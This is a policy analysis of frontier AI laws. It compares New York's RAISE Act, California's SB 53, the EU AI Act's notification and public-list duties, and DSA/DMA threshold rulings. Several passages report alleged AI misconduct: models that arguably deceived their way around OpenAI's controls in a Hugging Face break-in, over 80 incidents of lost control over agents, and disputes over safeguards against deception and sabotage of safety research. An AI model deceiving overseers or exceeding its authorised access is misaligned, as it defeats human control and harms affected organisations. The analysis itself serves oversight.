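Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, repeals and replaces the original article, so descriptions of the RAISE Act from 2025 are mostly out of date. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

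New York now uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the two laws have the same requirements for frameworks and transparency reports and the same definition of catastrophic risk.

The main difference is that New York requires large frontier developers to identify themselves. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) reproduces the section that bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. They must renew the statement every two years and when the model's ownership changes. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement should give the company's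 identity, its contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, its owners. Registered developers also share the cost of administering the scheme.

The filings go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), DIGIT opened its online portal on 10 November 2026, and neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company as covered.

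| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue, including affiliates | Same |
| Filing to say that the developer is covered | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years |
| Contribution to the regulator's costs | None | A share, paid by large developers |
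| Safety framework and model reports | Published | Published, with the same contents |
| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Where reports go | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT |
| Whistleblower protection in the law itself | Yes | No |

The last row is based on *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which finds that the RAISE Act is unusual among such frameworks in lacking whistleblower protections. New York therefore lacks one of California's few ways of learning that a company has misjudged whether it is covered.

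Unlike the EU notification, New York's filing concerns the company rather than a particular model, so a developer doesn't file again for each additional frontier model it trains. It still depends on self-assessment, because a company that believes it falls short of 10^26 operations will not register. However, it will give the state a list of the companies that consider themselves covered, and officials can ask about a prominent developer missing from it.

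DIGIT could make the filing more informative without new legislation. The statement must contain whatever information the office requires, so the office could ask for each model's compute estimate and the method behind it, roughly as the Commission does. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the new office can also make rules. California's Office of Emergency Services has the much narrower power under SB 53 to recognise federal incident-reporting standards as a substitute for the state's.

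New York is still building the capacity to do this. The governor announced the oversight office's first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

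### California's first year

The largest developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53. The legislature noted this in its findings but judged that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. For these companies, the law mainly made a voluntary document binding, so the public disputes in 2026 have been about whether a company followed its framework and what it had to report. No dispute over whether a particular developer meets the coverage tests has become public. This may mean that the tests are easy to apply to the best-known companies, but it is weak evidence about companies that only narrowly meet or miss them.

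The first dispute, over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, began within weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research when its cybersecurity risk is "high". GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI put in that category. In February, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported an allegation by the watchdog group the Midas Project that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

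OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this model lacked it. The company also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy and relied on stand-in tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not think the framework was ambiguous.

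SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, but it has no such exception for a developer that fails to comply with its own framework. If a court read the framework as the Midas Project does, OpenAI's honest belief in a different reading might not protect it, although it could affect the size of the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies beyond following a plan of their own choosing.

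The Hugging Face break-in in July exposed a different weakness. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to state officials, the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The models arguably used deception to get around OpenAI's controls, but OpenAI was testing their hacking skills at the time, and reporting on that ground would also have required showing that the episode materially increased catastrophic risk. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, which its author, state senator Scott Wiener, told Pho was a mistake.

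OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover an event like the Hugging Face break-in without requiring deaths or a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI also has something to gain from the change. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one technology executive pointed out that a large company can absorb the cost of such safeguards more easily than its competitors. That is a fair point about OpenAI's motive, but not a reason to oppose reporting break-ins.

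California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

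These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the suit. A spokesperson said the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The figure of 80, if correct, came from a state investigation of one company after a notorious break-in. SB 53's routine reports may have produced some of the same information, but they are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to start publishing anonymised totals until 2027. No penalty case under SB 53 itself has become public.

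*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that on 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations by 16 November on measures including expanded incident reporting and mandatory independent verification. Ziosi and her co-authors also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the law's effect for years. Illinois has enacted a similar law that adds an audit requirement, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the Illinois law with California's and New York's.

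### The federal duty that came first, and pre-emption

The United States briefly had a national reporting duty much closer to the EU's. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industry and national security, to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop the largest models. Until the Commerce Department set a different threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their models, who held the weights, and the results of adversarial testing.

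The order also required anyone who acquired or owned a computing cluster with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second to report it. At full speed, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days. These reports would have given the government some means of checking on developers that had not reported, because it could have asked what a cluster's owner or customers were training on it. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has an equivalent requirement.

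In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never completed the rule. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Eight months later California adopted the same threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" but did not require developers to tell the government when a model had met it.

Since then the federal government has put more effort into limiting state AI laws than into replacing them. Congress rejected a first proposal to ban state regulation of AI. Bonta and 35 other attorneys general then opposed a similar provision in a defence bill, and he also objected to a Federal Communications Commission inquiry into pre-empting state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive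 order against state AI laws. The order could not repeal those laws, but it could put pressure on states through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes the RAISE Act as the first major state AI law passed despite the order.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute has displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act or created a new duty to report large training runs. A comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still before Congress in mid-November. The main federal addition is a self-regulatory safety framework from Trump, which companies had begun to adopt by October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

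SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Where it does apply, the Office of Emergency Services can recognise a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer could then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and breaching that standard would also violate SB 53. Because this option covers only incident reports, developers would still have to decide for themselves whether they had reached 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

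## Public lists and the confidentiality of what is notified

California has no register of the developers its law covers. Article 52(6) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets.

The provision is a single sentence that sets no deadline for the first version of the list and does not specify what an entry must contain. A model's name alone might be enough, or the Commission could add the developer, the date and whether the model entered the category through notification or designation. A developer's duties apply whether or not its model appears on the list.

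The trade secrets exception could justify omitting a detail, or a model unknown outside the company, but it can hardly justify having no list, because the names of models on public sale are not secret.

### No list so far

The Commission has had this duty since August 2025, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published a list. Its page for Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list, and its July announcement of its new powers, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, does not mention one. The Commission did use that announcement to publish the names of more than 180 organisations that had signed a voluntary code on AI-generated content.

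The Commission has been more guarded about the companies it supervises. Virkkunen did not name the firms that received the first information requests in August, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that more than 30 firms received them and that the Commission has not published a full list.

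The Commission has not publicly explained why the list is missing. It may be waiting for the review of the compute threshold, since a higher threshold could remove many entries soon after publication. It may also still be assessing developers' arguments that their models should be left out. Neither reason would prevent it from publishing a partial list of models whose status nobody disputes.

### What a notification could reveal

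A basic notification contains a compute figure and an account of how the developer estimated it. The figure gives the size of the training run. The account can reveal more, because a reader who has the inputs to the hardware-based formula can rearrange it. Suppose a developer plans to pre-train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 50% utilisation. The running time is:

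L = C ÷ (N × H × U) = 5 × 10^25 ÷ (20,000 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 5 × 10^6 seconds

The training run would take about 58 days. A rival that saw the filing and knew the start date could work out roughly when training would end. The rival could also estimate the cost from the roughly 28 million chip-hours required, and would learn how efficiently the developer uses its chips.

The filing also reveals that the model exists. Larkfield, the invented developer from the earlier timeline, notified the Commission 115 days before releasing its model. A rival that knew about the model in May could have released its own sooner. Any arguments for leaving the model out would reveal even more about it.

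Some notified information, such as the model's existence, stops being sensitive once the developer releases the model, but the way the developer selected its data could be valuable to competitors for years.

### How the Commission must protect it

Article 78 of the Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission and others involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. It protects trade secrets in particular, along with investigations and public and national security. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must keep it secure and must delete it once they no longer need it. The European Commission says that EU SEND, the platform through which developers file, also ensures the integrity and authenticity of filings, so nobody can alter one unnoticed or send one in another company's name.

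Article 78 does allow the Commission to exchange information and warnings with member states, and to pass confidential information to regulators outside the EU if it has a confidentiality arrangement with them.

Information also doesn't become a trade secret just because a company calls it one. Margoni and King (2026) explain in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that EU law protects information only if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The name of a model on public sale isn't secret, so it doesn't qualify, but the existence of an unannounced model normally would. The compute figure for a released model is a harder case, because developers often keep it to themselves but outsiders may already have estimated it to within a factor of three.

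Margoni and King argue that a company should have to substantiate its claim to secrecy, and that an authority rather than the company should decide on it and record reasons that can be reviewed. They rely partly on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a data protection case in which the EU's Court of Justice rejected blanket claims of trade secrecy and required an authority or court to weigh the interests in each case. Their argument applies to the public list only by analogy, because their article is about the public summaries of training data and the case concerned one person's right to information about herself.

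A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that under Article 78 a company can often block access merely by asserting confidentiality. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) has since made this harder in evaluations of models and proceedings that could lead to a fine. In those proceedings, the European Commission can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy, document by document, and to supply a redacted version. If the company does neither, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. To disclose something over a company's objection, the Commission must give reasons and at least a week's notice.

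These rules could matter if the Commission later used a notification as evidence, though they do not govern routine notifications. If the Commission added Larkfield's filing to the case file against a rival, the rival's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read it in full under strict conditions, but the rival's own staff could not.

### Requests for the documents

Anyone in the EU can ask the Commission for a document under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU law on public access to documents. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Normally it must examine the document and release the parts that do no harm.

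The EU courts let the Commission presume that disclosing certain kinds of file would cause harm, without examining each document. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, lists merger control, state aid and infringement proceedings among them. In December 2024, the Commission wrote a list of such presumptions into its rules. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* objects that the Commission cites no court authority for extending them to the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), two EU laws on online platforms. Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice* (2025) reports that the environmental group ClientEarth challenged the new rules in court in September 2025.

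The closest precedent for an AI notification is a dispute over the risk report that the social network X prepared for 2023 under the DSA. The Commission refused a request for the report, presuming that disclosure would harm X's commercial interests and the Commission's investigation of the company. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found it unreasonable to apply a general presumption of harm to such a report.

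According to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report*, the Commission then argued that it could not itself assess what was commercially sensitive. The Ombudsman replied that the law on access to documents requires the Commission to do so. In her final decision, on 7 May 2026, she confirmed a finding of maladministration. The Commission had not followed her recommendation (Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*), and she cannot force it to.

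Her reasoning would only partly help someone who requested an AI notification, because it relied on the DSA's requirement that platforms eventually publish their risk reports. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish the list but not the notifications themselves. The argument for disclosure would therefore be strong for the names of notified models already on sale and much weaker for the compute calculations.

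### Who would use a list

Firms that modify other companies' models probably have the most to gain from a public list. When such a firm cannot estimate the original model's training compute, the compute threshold for becoming a provider itself is 100 times higher if the original model has systemic risk. The firm may have no reliable way to find out whether the original model does.

A list would also help firms that build products on open models. A firm that found the model it used on the list would know that the open-source exemption did not apply, and that the developer had to give it the documentation on capabilities and limitations described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

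Researchers could check a public list for omissions. AIAL found that OpenAI had published a training-data summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. One summary may be enough if Luna is the base model for Sol, but AIAL could not tell whether it is. A list that grouped the released versions of each model would settle such questions. Competitors could also notice that a comparable model was missing. Firms that build on a model can lodge a formal complaint, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

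A model's absence from the list would not prove a breach. The model might be below the threshold or unavailable in the EU, or the Commission might have accepted the developer's arguments for leaving it out. The Commission could remove some of this uncertainty by also publicly naming the released models it had left out for that last reason.

### Listing a model only at release

Developers' most serious objection to a public list is that it could expose their plans. They could also object to the label, because customers may take "systemic risk" to mean that a model is unsafe, when it mainly reflects the model's capabilities. Industry has raised related concerns about other parts of the Act. In its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA Europe asked for better safeguards for the integrity and security of models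 in the rules on evaluations and fines.

The Commission could meet the first objection by choosing carefully when to list a model. Larkfield's timeline gives four possible dates.

| When the Commission adds the model | Date | What rivals learn | What customers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| On notification | 15 May | A large training run is under way, 115 days before release | Little, because they cannot use the model yet |
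| When training compute passes 10^25 FLOP | 19 July | A large model is in development, 50 days before release | Little, for the same reason |
| On release | 7 September | That the model is above the threshold | Its status from the first day |
| After the Commission decides on Larkfield's arguments | 26 October | Nothing, if the Commission accepts them and leaves the model off | Its status 49 days late, or no entry |

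Release is the best of the four dates. It also fits the Act's exclusion of models still in research and development. The Commission would have to mark Larkfield's entry as under assessment, then delete it in October if it accepted the arguments.

Larkfield might dislike even that, because the deletion would amount to a public finding that its model did not match the leaders, seven weeks after a launch at which it had probably advertised that it did. But the finding could be useful to customers, and it might discourage developers from understating their models' abilities to the Commission.

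If the Commission listed a model at release, the entry would not show whether the developer had notified on time. The Commission could fix this by including the notification date, which by then would reveal only part of a finished development schedule.

The other weakness, that a model used only inside a company might never appear on the list, is harder to fix. Even where the Act covers such a model, naming it would reveal its existence, which listing at release is meant to avoid. The Commission could instead publish the total number of notified models that have not been released, but with so few frontier developers, competitors might guess whose they were.

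### Redaction and secrecy in California and New York

California ties most publication to release as well, as Huxiu notes.

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published safety framework and transparency reports where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years, and the attorney general could later demand it. But no official reviews redactions before publication, so the developer judges its own claims to secrecy, a practice that Margoni and King criticise in the EU.

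SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports, summaries of risks from developers' internal use of their models, and whistleblowers' reports from California's Public Records Act. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised annual reports that leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Anonymity will be difficult with so few developers, because readers could match a distinctive incident to press coverage. If the office publishes only totals to prevent this, readers will not learn from the report which companies have a problem. The totals will also include only incidents that meet SB 53's narrow definitions, so they may omit most of the losses of control that California's attorney general alleges at OpenAI.

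New York modelled its rules for frameworks and transparency reports on California's, so developers there can redact on much the same grounds. The state's Freedom of Information Law separately lets agencies withhold trade secrets and company records whose release would seriously harm the company's competitive position.

New York's disclosure statement raises fewer confidentiality problems because it identifies a company rather than a model. The state could publish the names of the companies that have filed one without revealing a training run or a release date. A firm that needs to know the status of a particular model would find such a register less useful than the EU's planned list.

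## Platform rules: self-reported user counts and rebuttals

The EU already publishes a list like the one the AI Act requires, but for online services. The European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* gives a user count, usually reported by the company itself, for each of the 28 very large online platforms (VLOPs) and search engines (VLOSEs) under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The related Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires large companies to notify the Commission when they meet certain thresholds and lets them argue for an exemption. The Commission has applied both laws since 2023, and the EU's courts have ruled on several of its decisions.

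### How the Digital Services Act counts users

Article 24(2) of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines, except small companies, to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least once every six months. The Commission designates any service with 45 million or more, about a tenth of the EU's population, as very large. Extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. They include assessing the service's risks to elections, minors and public security, and paying for independent audits.

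A company publishes its user count whether it has 5 million users or 200 million, and the Commission compares that count with the threshold. The company doesn't have to tell the Commission that it has passed the threshold. Garot's *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* lists the three sources that the DSA allows the Commission to use: the published figures, answers to requests from the Commission or national regulators, and any other information available to the Commission.

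The DSA's count of "active recipients" includes anyone who sees content on the platform, even without registering, clicking or buying anything. Companies must avoid counting the same person twice and should leave out bots where possible, but they may not track people to do so. They may also ignore accidental visits. According to Garot, the EU's General Court accepted that the minimum length of a counted visit could range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. A company near the threshold could therefore lower its count by choosing a longer minimum, much as an AI developer could lower its compute estimate by assuming lower utilisation.

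The DSA lets the Commission fix a binding counting method through a delegated act, but the Commission published only guidance in 2023.

Companies sometimes report user counts just high enough to make the stricter rules apply to them. The Commission's list includes the gaming platform Roblox, with 46.6 million users, and the adult site XNXX, with exactly 45 million. This is some evidence of honest reporting, but the list cannot show how many companies chose a counting method that left them just below 45 million.

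### Zalando and Amazon

The fashion retailer Zalando disputed which of its users should count. It sells its own stock and lets other shops sell through its site, and only the other shops' listings make it an online platform under the DSA. More than 83 million people used the site each month. Zalando estimated from the value of the other shops' sales that only about 30 million of these people counted.

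The General Court rejected that estimate in September 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025) explains that when Zalando and another shop sold the same product, they shared one product page. Customers learned who the seller was only after a step such as choosing a size. Zalando could not tell which people had seen other shops' listings, so the Commission could treat all 83 million as having seen them.

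Zalando also argued that the rules were too vague because every company could count differently. According to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the court answered that the DSA leaves the company responsible for choosing a reliable method that does not underestimate its users. The court was less worried about overestimates, since designation depends only on whether a service passes the threshold. Zalando has appealed to the Court of Justice.

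Amazon's user count was not in dispute. The judgment in *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025) records that on 17 February 2023 Amazon published a statement that its store had more than 45 million users, without giving an exact figure. Five days later the Commission sent Amazon its preliminary findings. Amazon challenged the designation rules, and the General Court upheld its designation in November 2025.

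### The adult sites

In December 2023 the Commission designated the adult sites Pornhub, Stripchat and XVideos. It lists XVideos with 160 million users, a figure the site reported itself. The Commission notes that it determined for itself whether Pornhub and Stripchat had more or fewer than 45 million.

Pornhub's owner, Aylo, said it was surprised by its designation as a very large online platform (VLOP) "given our significantly lower published figures", according to Brussels Signal's *Pornhub puts up stiff opposition to EC over size measurement* (2024). At a November 2025 hearing, Aylo argued that the Commission had relied on flawed data (Brandstätter, 2025, *Pornhub asks EU judges to overturn its VLOP status*). Garot lists the case as still pending in 2026.

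The DSA requires the Commission to end a designation once a service has stayed below the threshold for a full year. The Commission ended Stripchat's in May 2025, having determined that the site was below 45 million users. The General Court still ruled on the original decision and upheld it on 14 October 2026 (Baldari (2026), in *Il Tribunale UE conferma*). InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) lists legal certainty, equal treatment, the duty to give reasons and the right to a hearing among the issues. The ruling is therefore better evidence that the Commission may override a company's count than that the Commission's own count was accurate.

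Designated companies have a reason to report lower user numbers, because a year below the threshold releases them from the extra duties. By March 2025, XVideos and other designated adult sites were reporting declines (Tar and Hersey 2025, *XVideos loses appeal on ad duty*). The declines may be real, and the Commission can check them against outside data.

### The rulings on supervisory fees

Designated companies pay the Commission an annual fee that depends partly on their number of users. Counts made by different methods would have divided the cost unfairly, so the Commission made its own for 2023. The General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) describes how the Commission used data from the market-research firms Sensor Tower and Similarweb and applied one method to every service. TikTok and Meta challenged their fees.

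In September 2025 the General Court annulled the fee decisions. It accepted that the Commission could use outside estimates, but held that the common method belonged in a delegated act rather than in decisions addressed to individual companies. The fees stayed in force provisionally, and the Commission had a year to adopt one. The court also said that the user count must mean the same thing throughout the DSA. Garot concludes that the Commission now has to fix a single method for designation as well as fees, although legislators had made this optional. The Commission has appealed.

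Taken with Zalando, the fee rulings let the Commission hold companies to the threshold without a common method for counting users, but not impose such a method informally. An AI developer could cite the fee rulings if the Commission treated its non-binding guidelines on counting compute as compulsory. The argument would do little for a developer whose compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP under every reasonable method.

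### ChatGPT search

OpenAI publishes a user count for ChatGPT's search feature, not for ChatGPT as a whole. The first two figures in the table are from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the last is from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page.

| Count | Average monthly users in the EU |
|---|---|
| As of 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million |
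| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| Published 22 October 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Published 27 April 2026 | 159.1 million |
| Six months to 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million |

These public figures showed in spring 2025 that ChatGPT search was close to the threshold, and the next count put it far above. The Commission then took ten months to designate it, doing so on 31 August 2026. It had to decide whether a chatbot that can search the web is a search engine, though it did not dispute OpenAI's number. A Commission spokesman said it would assess large language models case by case (GDN Online).

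Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the DSA defines a search engine as a service that can in principle search all websites, which ChatGPT could do once it had web access. They note that people who use search are only part of ChatGPT's EU audience, because many conversations don't use the web. It is unclear how much of the rest of the product the new duties will cover, though they think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a "related system".

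ChatGPT is designated in early December 2026, but the extra duties do not apply until January 2027, more than fourteen months after OpenAI first published a count above the threshold. The AI Act avoids this kind of delay, but it leaves the developer to decide whether its model is covered, which OpenAI did not have to do under the DSA.

### Notification under the Digital Markets Act

The DMA is closer to the AI Act's procedure. It regulates "gatekeepers", companies that businesses depend on to reach customers, and it covers particular services such as search engines, browsers, social networks and messaging apps. Under Article 3, a company is presumed to be a gatekeeper for a service if it meets all of these thresholds:

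- The company had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the service in at least three member states.
- The service had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year.
- The service met both user thresholds in each of the last three financial years.

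The company must notify the Commission within two months of meeting the thresholds. The Commission then has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate the company a gatekeeper, and most of the gatekeeper's duties apply six months after designation. When the DMA began to apply in May 2023, companies had until 3 July to notify. The Commission designated the first six gatekeepers in early September: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

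A company that fails to notify, or that supplies incomplete or misleading information, can be fined up to 1% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission can also designate a company that has not notified. A company of this size would find it hard to go unnoticed, because investors and market researchers already follow its turnover, market value and users.

The Commission can also designate platforms that fall below the thresholds, as it can with models under the AI Act. In April 2024, after an investigation, it designated Apple's iPadOS, which had too few end users to meet the thresholds.

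### Which rebuttals succeeded

Along with its notification, a company can argue that, exceptionally, a service that meets the thresholds isn't an important gateway, or that the company doesn't meet one of the DMA's other conditions. If the arguments do not "manifestly" call the presumption into question, the Commission can reject them immediately. If they do, it can open a market investigation to examine the evidence.

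| Service | The Commission's decision | The General Court's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser | Accepted in September 2023 without an investigation | None |
| Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service | Accepted in February 2024 after an investigation | Upheld for Edge, September 2026 |
| Apple's iMessage | Accepted in February 2024 after an investigation | None |
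| ByteDance's TikTok | Rejected in September 2023 | Upheld, July 2024 |
| Meta's Messenger | Rejected in September 2023 | Upheld, June 2026 |
| Meta's Marketplace | Rejected in September 2023 | Annulled, June 2026 |

Exemptions are meant to be exceptional, but the Commission left out seven services in the first round alone. A numerical threshold covers some services that are large but not important in the way legislators had in mind.

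ByteDance argued that its market value came mostly from China, that TikTok was much smaller in Europe than Facebook or Instagram, and that TikTok was a challenger whose users were also on other networks. The General Court found these arguments insufficient. ByteDance's value, together with TikTok's many European users, indicated that the company had the means to profit from those users. TikTok had also grown within a few years to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram in the EU, and had kept growing after its rivals copied its short videos.

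To rebut the presumption under the judgment, a company must supply evidence that the presumption is plainly doubtful for the service in question. A fact that makes the company look less powerful, such as where its profits come from, is not enough if the service still looks like a gateway. Under the DMA's recitals, the Commission should also disregard arguments that a company's conduct is efficient. The Commission similarly refuses to count safeguards when an AI developer argues that its model should be left out.

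Microsoft's arguments about Edge concerned the service itself. Edge comes installed on Windows, so it can pass 45 million users without many people relying on it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*, reports that the rival browser maker Opera drew the opposite conclusion because Windows users have to go through Edge to download any other browser, whether or not they keep using it. The General Court ruled that the Commission was entitled to accept Microsoft's arguments. Browser Choice Alliance objects in *EU court ruling preserves status quo* that Edge met every numerical threshold but was still not designated.

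The General Court upheld Meta's gatekeeper designation for Messenger but annulled it for Marketplace. On Messenger, it held that the Commission did not have to exclude from the user count people who also used Facebook, and did not need to open an investigation when Meta's arguments were too weak to call the presumption into question (Digital Watch's *EU court annuls Meta Marketplace designation*). On Marketplace, the Commission had relied on data from the three previous years. At the end of July 2023, between the notification deadline and the designation, Meta had limited how many listings each user could post. According to Agence Europe's *General Court annuls designation of Meta as gatekeeper only as regards Marketplace*, the limit removed the criterion the Commission had used to identify business users. The court held that the Commission should have taken the change into account and had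 not given adequate reasons.

### What carries over to AI models

The AI Act's guidelines use nearly the same test for rebuttals as the DMA, so the ByteDance and Meta rulings are the best available guide to how the courts might read it. However, under the DMA, arguments that manifestly call the presumption into question can lead to an investigation, in which the Commission decides whether the company has proved its case. The AI Act has no separate investigation stage, so its guidelines, read literally, would let an AI developer rebut the presumption with arguments that might only lead to an investigation if a platform made them, unless the Commission held the developer to the stricter wording of Article 52.

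| | DSA | DMA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company counts | Monthly EU users | Turnover or market value, end users and business users | Training compute |
| When it must count | Every six months | When it may meet the thresholds | Before and during training |
| Must it publish the count? | Yes | No | No |
| When the extra duties start | Four months after the company learns of its designation | Six months after designation | As soon as the model meets the condition |

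Outsiders can check a user count much more easily than training compute. Market-research firms estimate traffic to websites and apps every month, and the Commission has used their data for the fees. It has also overridden Pornhub's published figures. Outside estimates of training compute are rarely precise enough to justify overriding a developer's own figure near the threshold.

The principle behind the Zalando ruling could partly make up for this. Zalando lost because it could not separate the users who counted from those who did not, so the Commission could count them all. An AI developer may exclude failed experiments and safety tests from its compute total, but if its logs do not distinguish them from the training that produced the model, the Commission could argue by analogy that all the compute counts. The ruling interprets the DSA, so it would not settle the point, but it gives developers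 another reason to keep separate records.

Platforms also have to update their user counts regularly. One that undercounts in February has to publish again by August, and a sudden fall would invite questions. Because services below the threshold publish as well, regulators and journalists can watch one approach it, as they could with ChatGPT search. By contrast, training compute only accumulates, and it stops changing once the developer stops training the model. A developer that wrongly puts its total at 9 × 10^24 FLOP files nothing, and no later routine count will expose the mistake. It also can't lower the total by changing the product, as Meta did with Marketplace's user count.

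The AI Office could copy part of the DSA without new legislation. Most developers of general-purpose models must already record training compute in their technical documentation, which the office can request. Every year, it could ask for the figures for all models above, say, 3 × 10^24 FLOP to see which were close to the threshold. This would miss some open-source developers, who are exempt from keeping the documentation.

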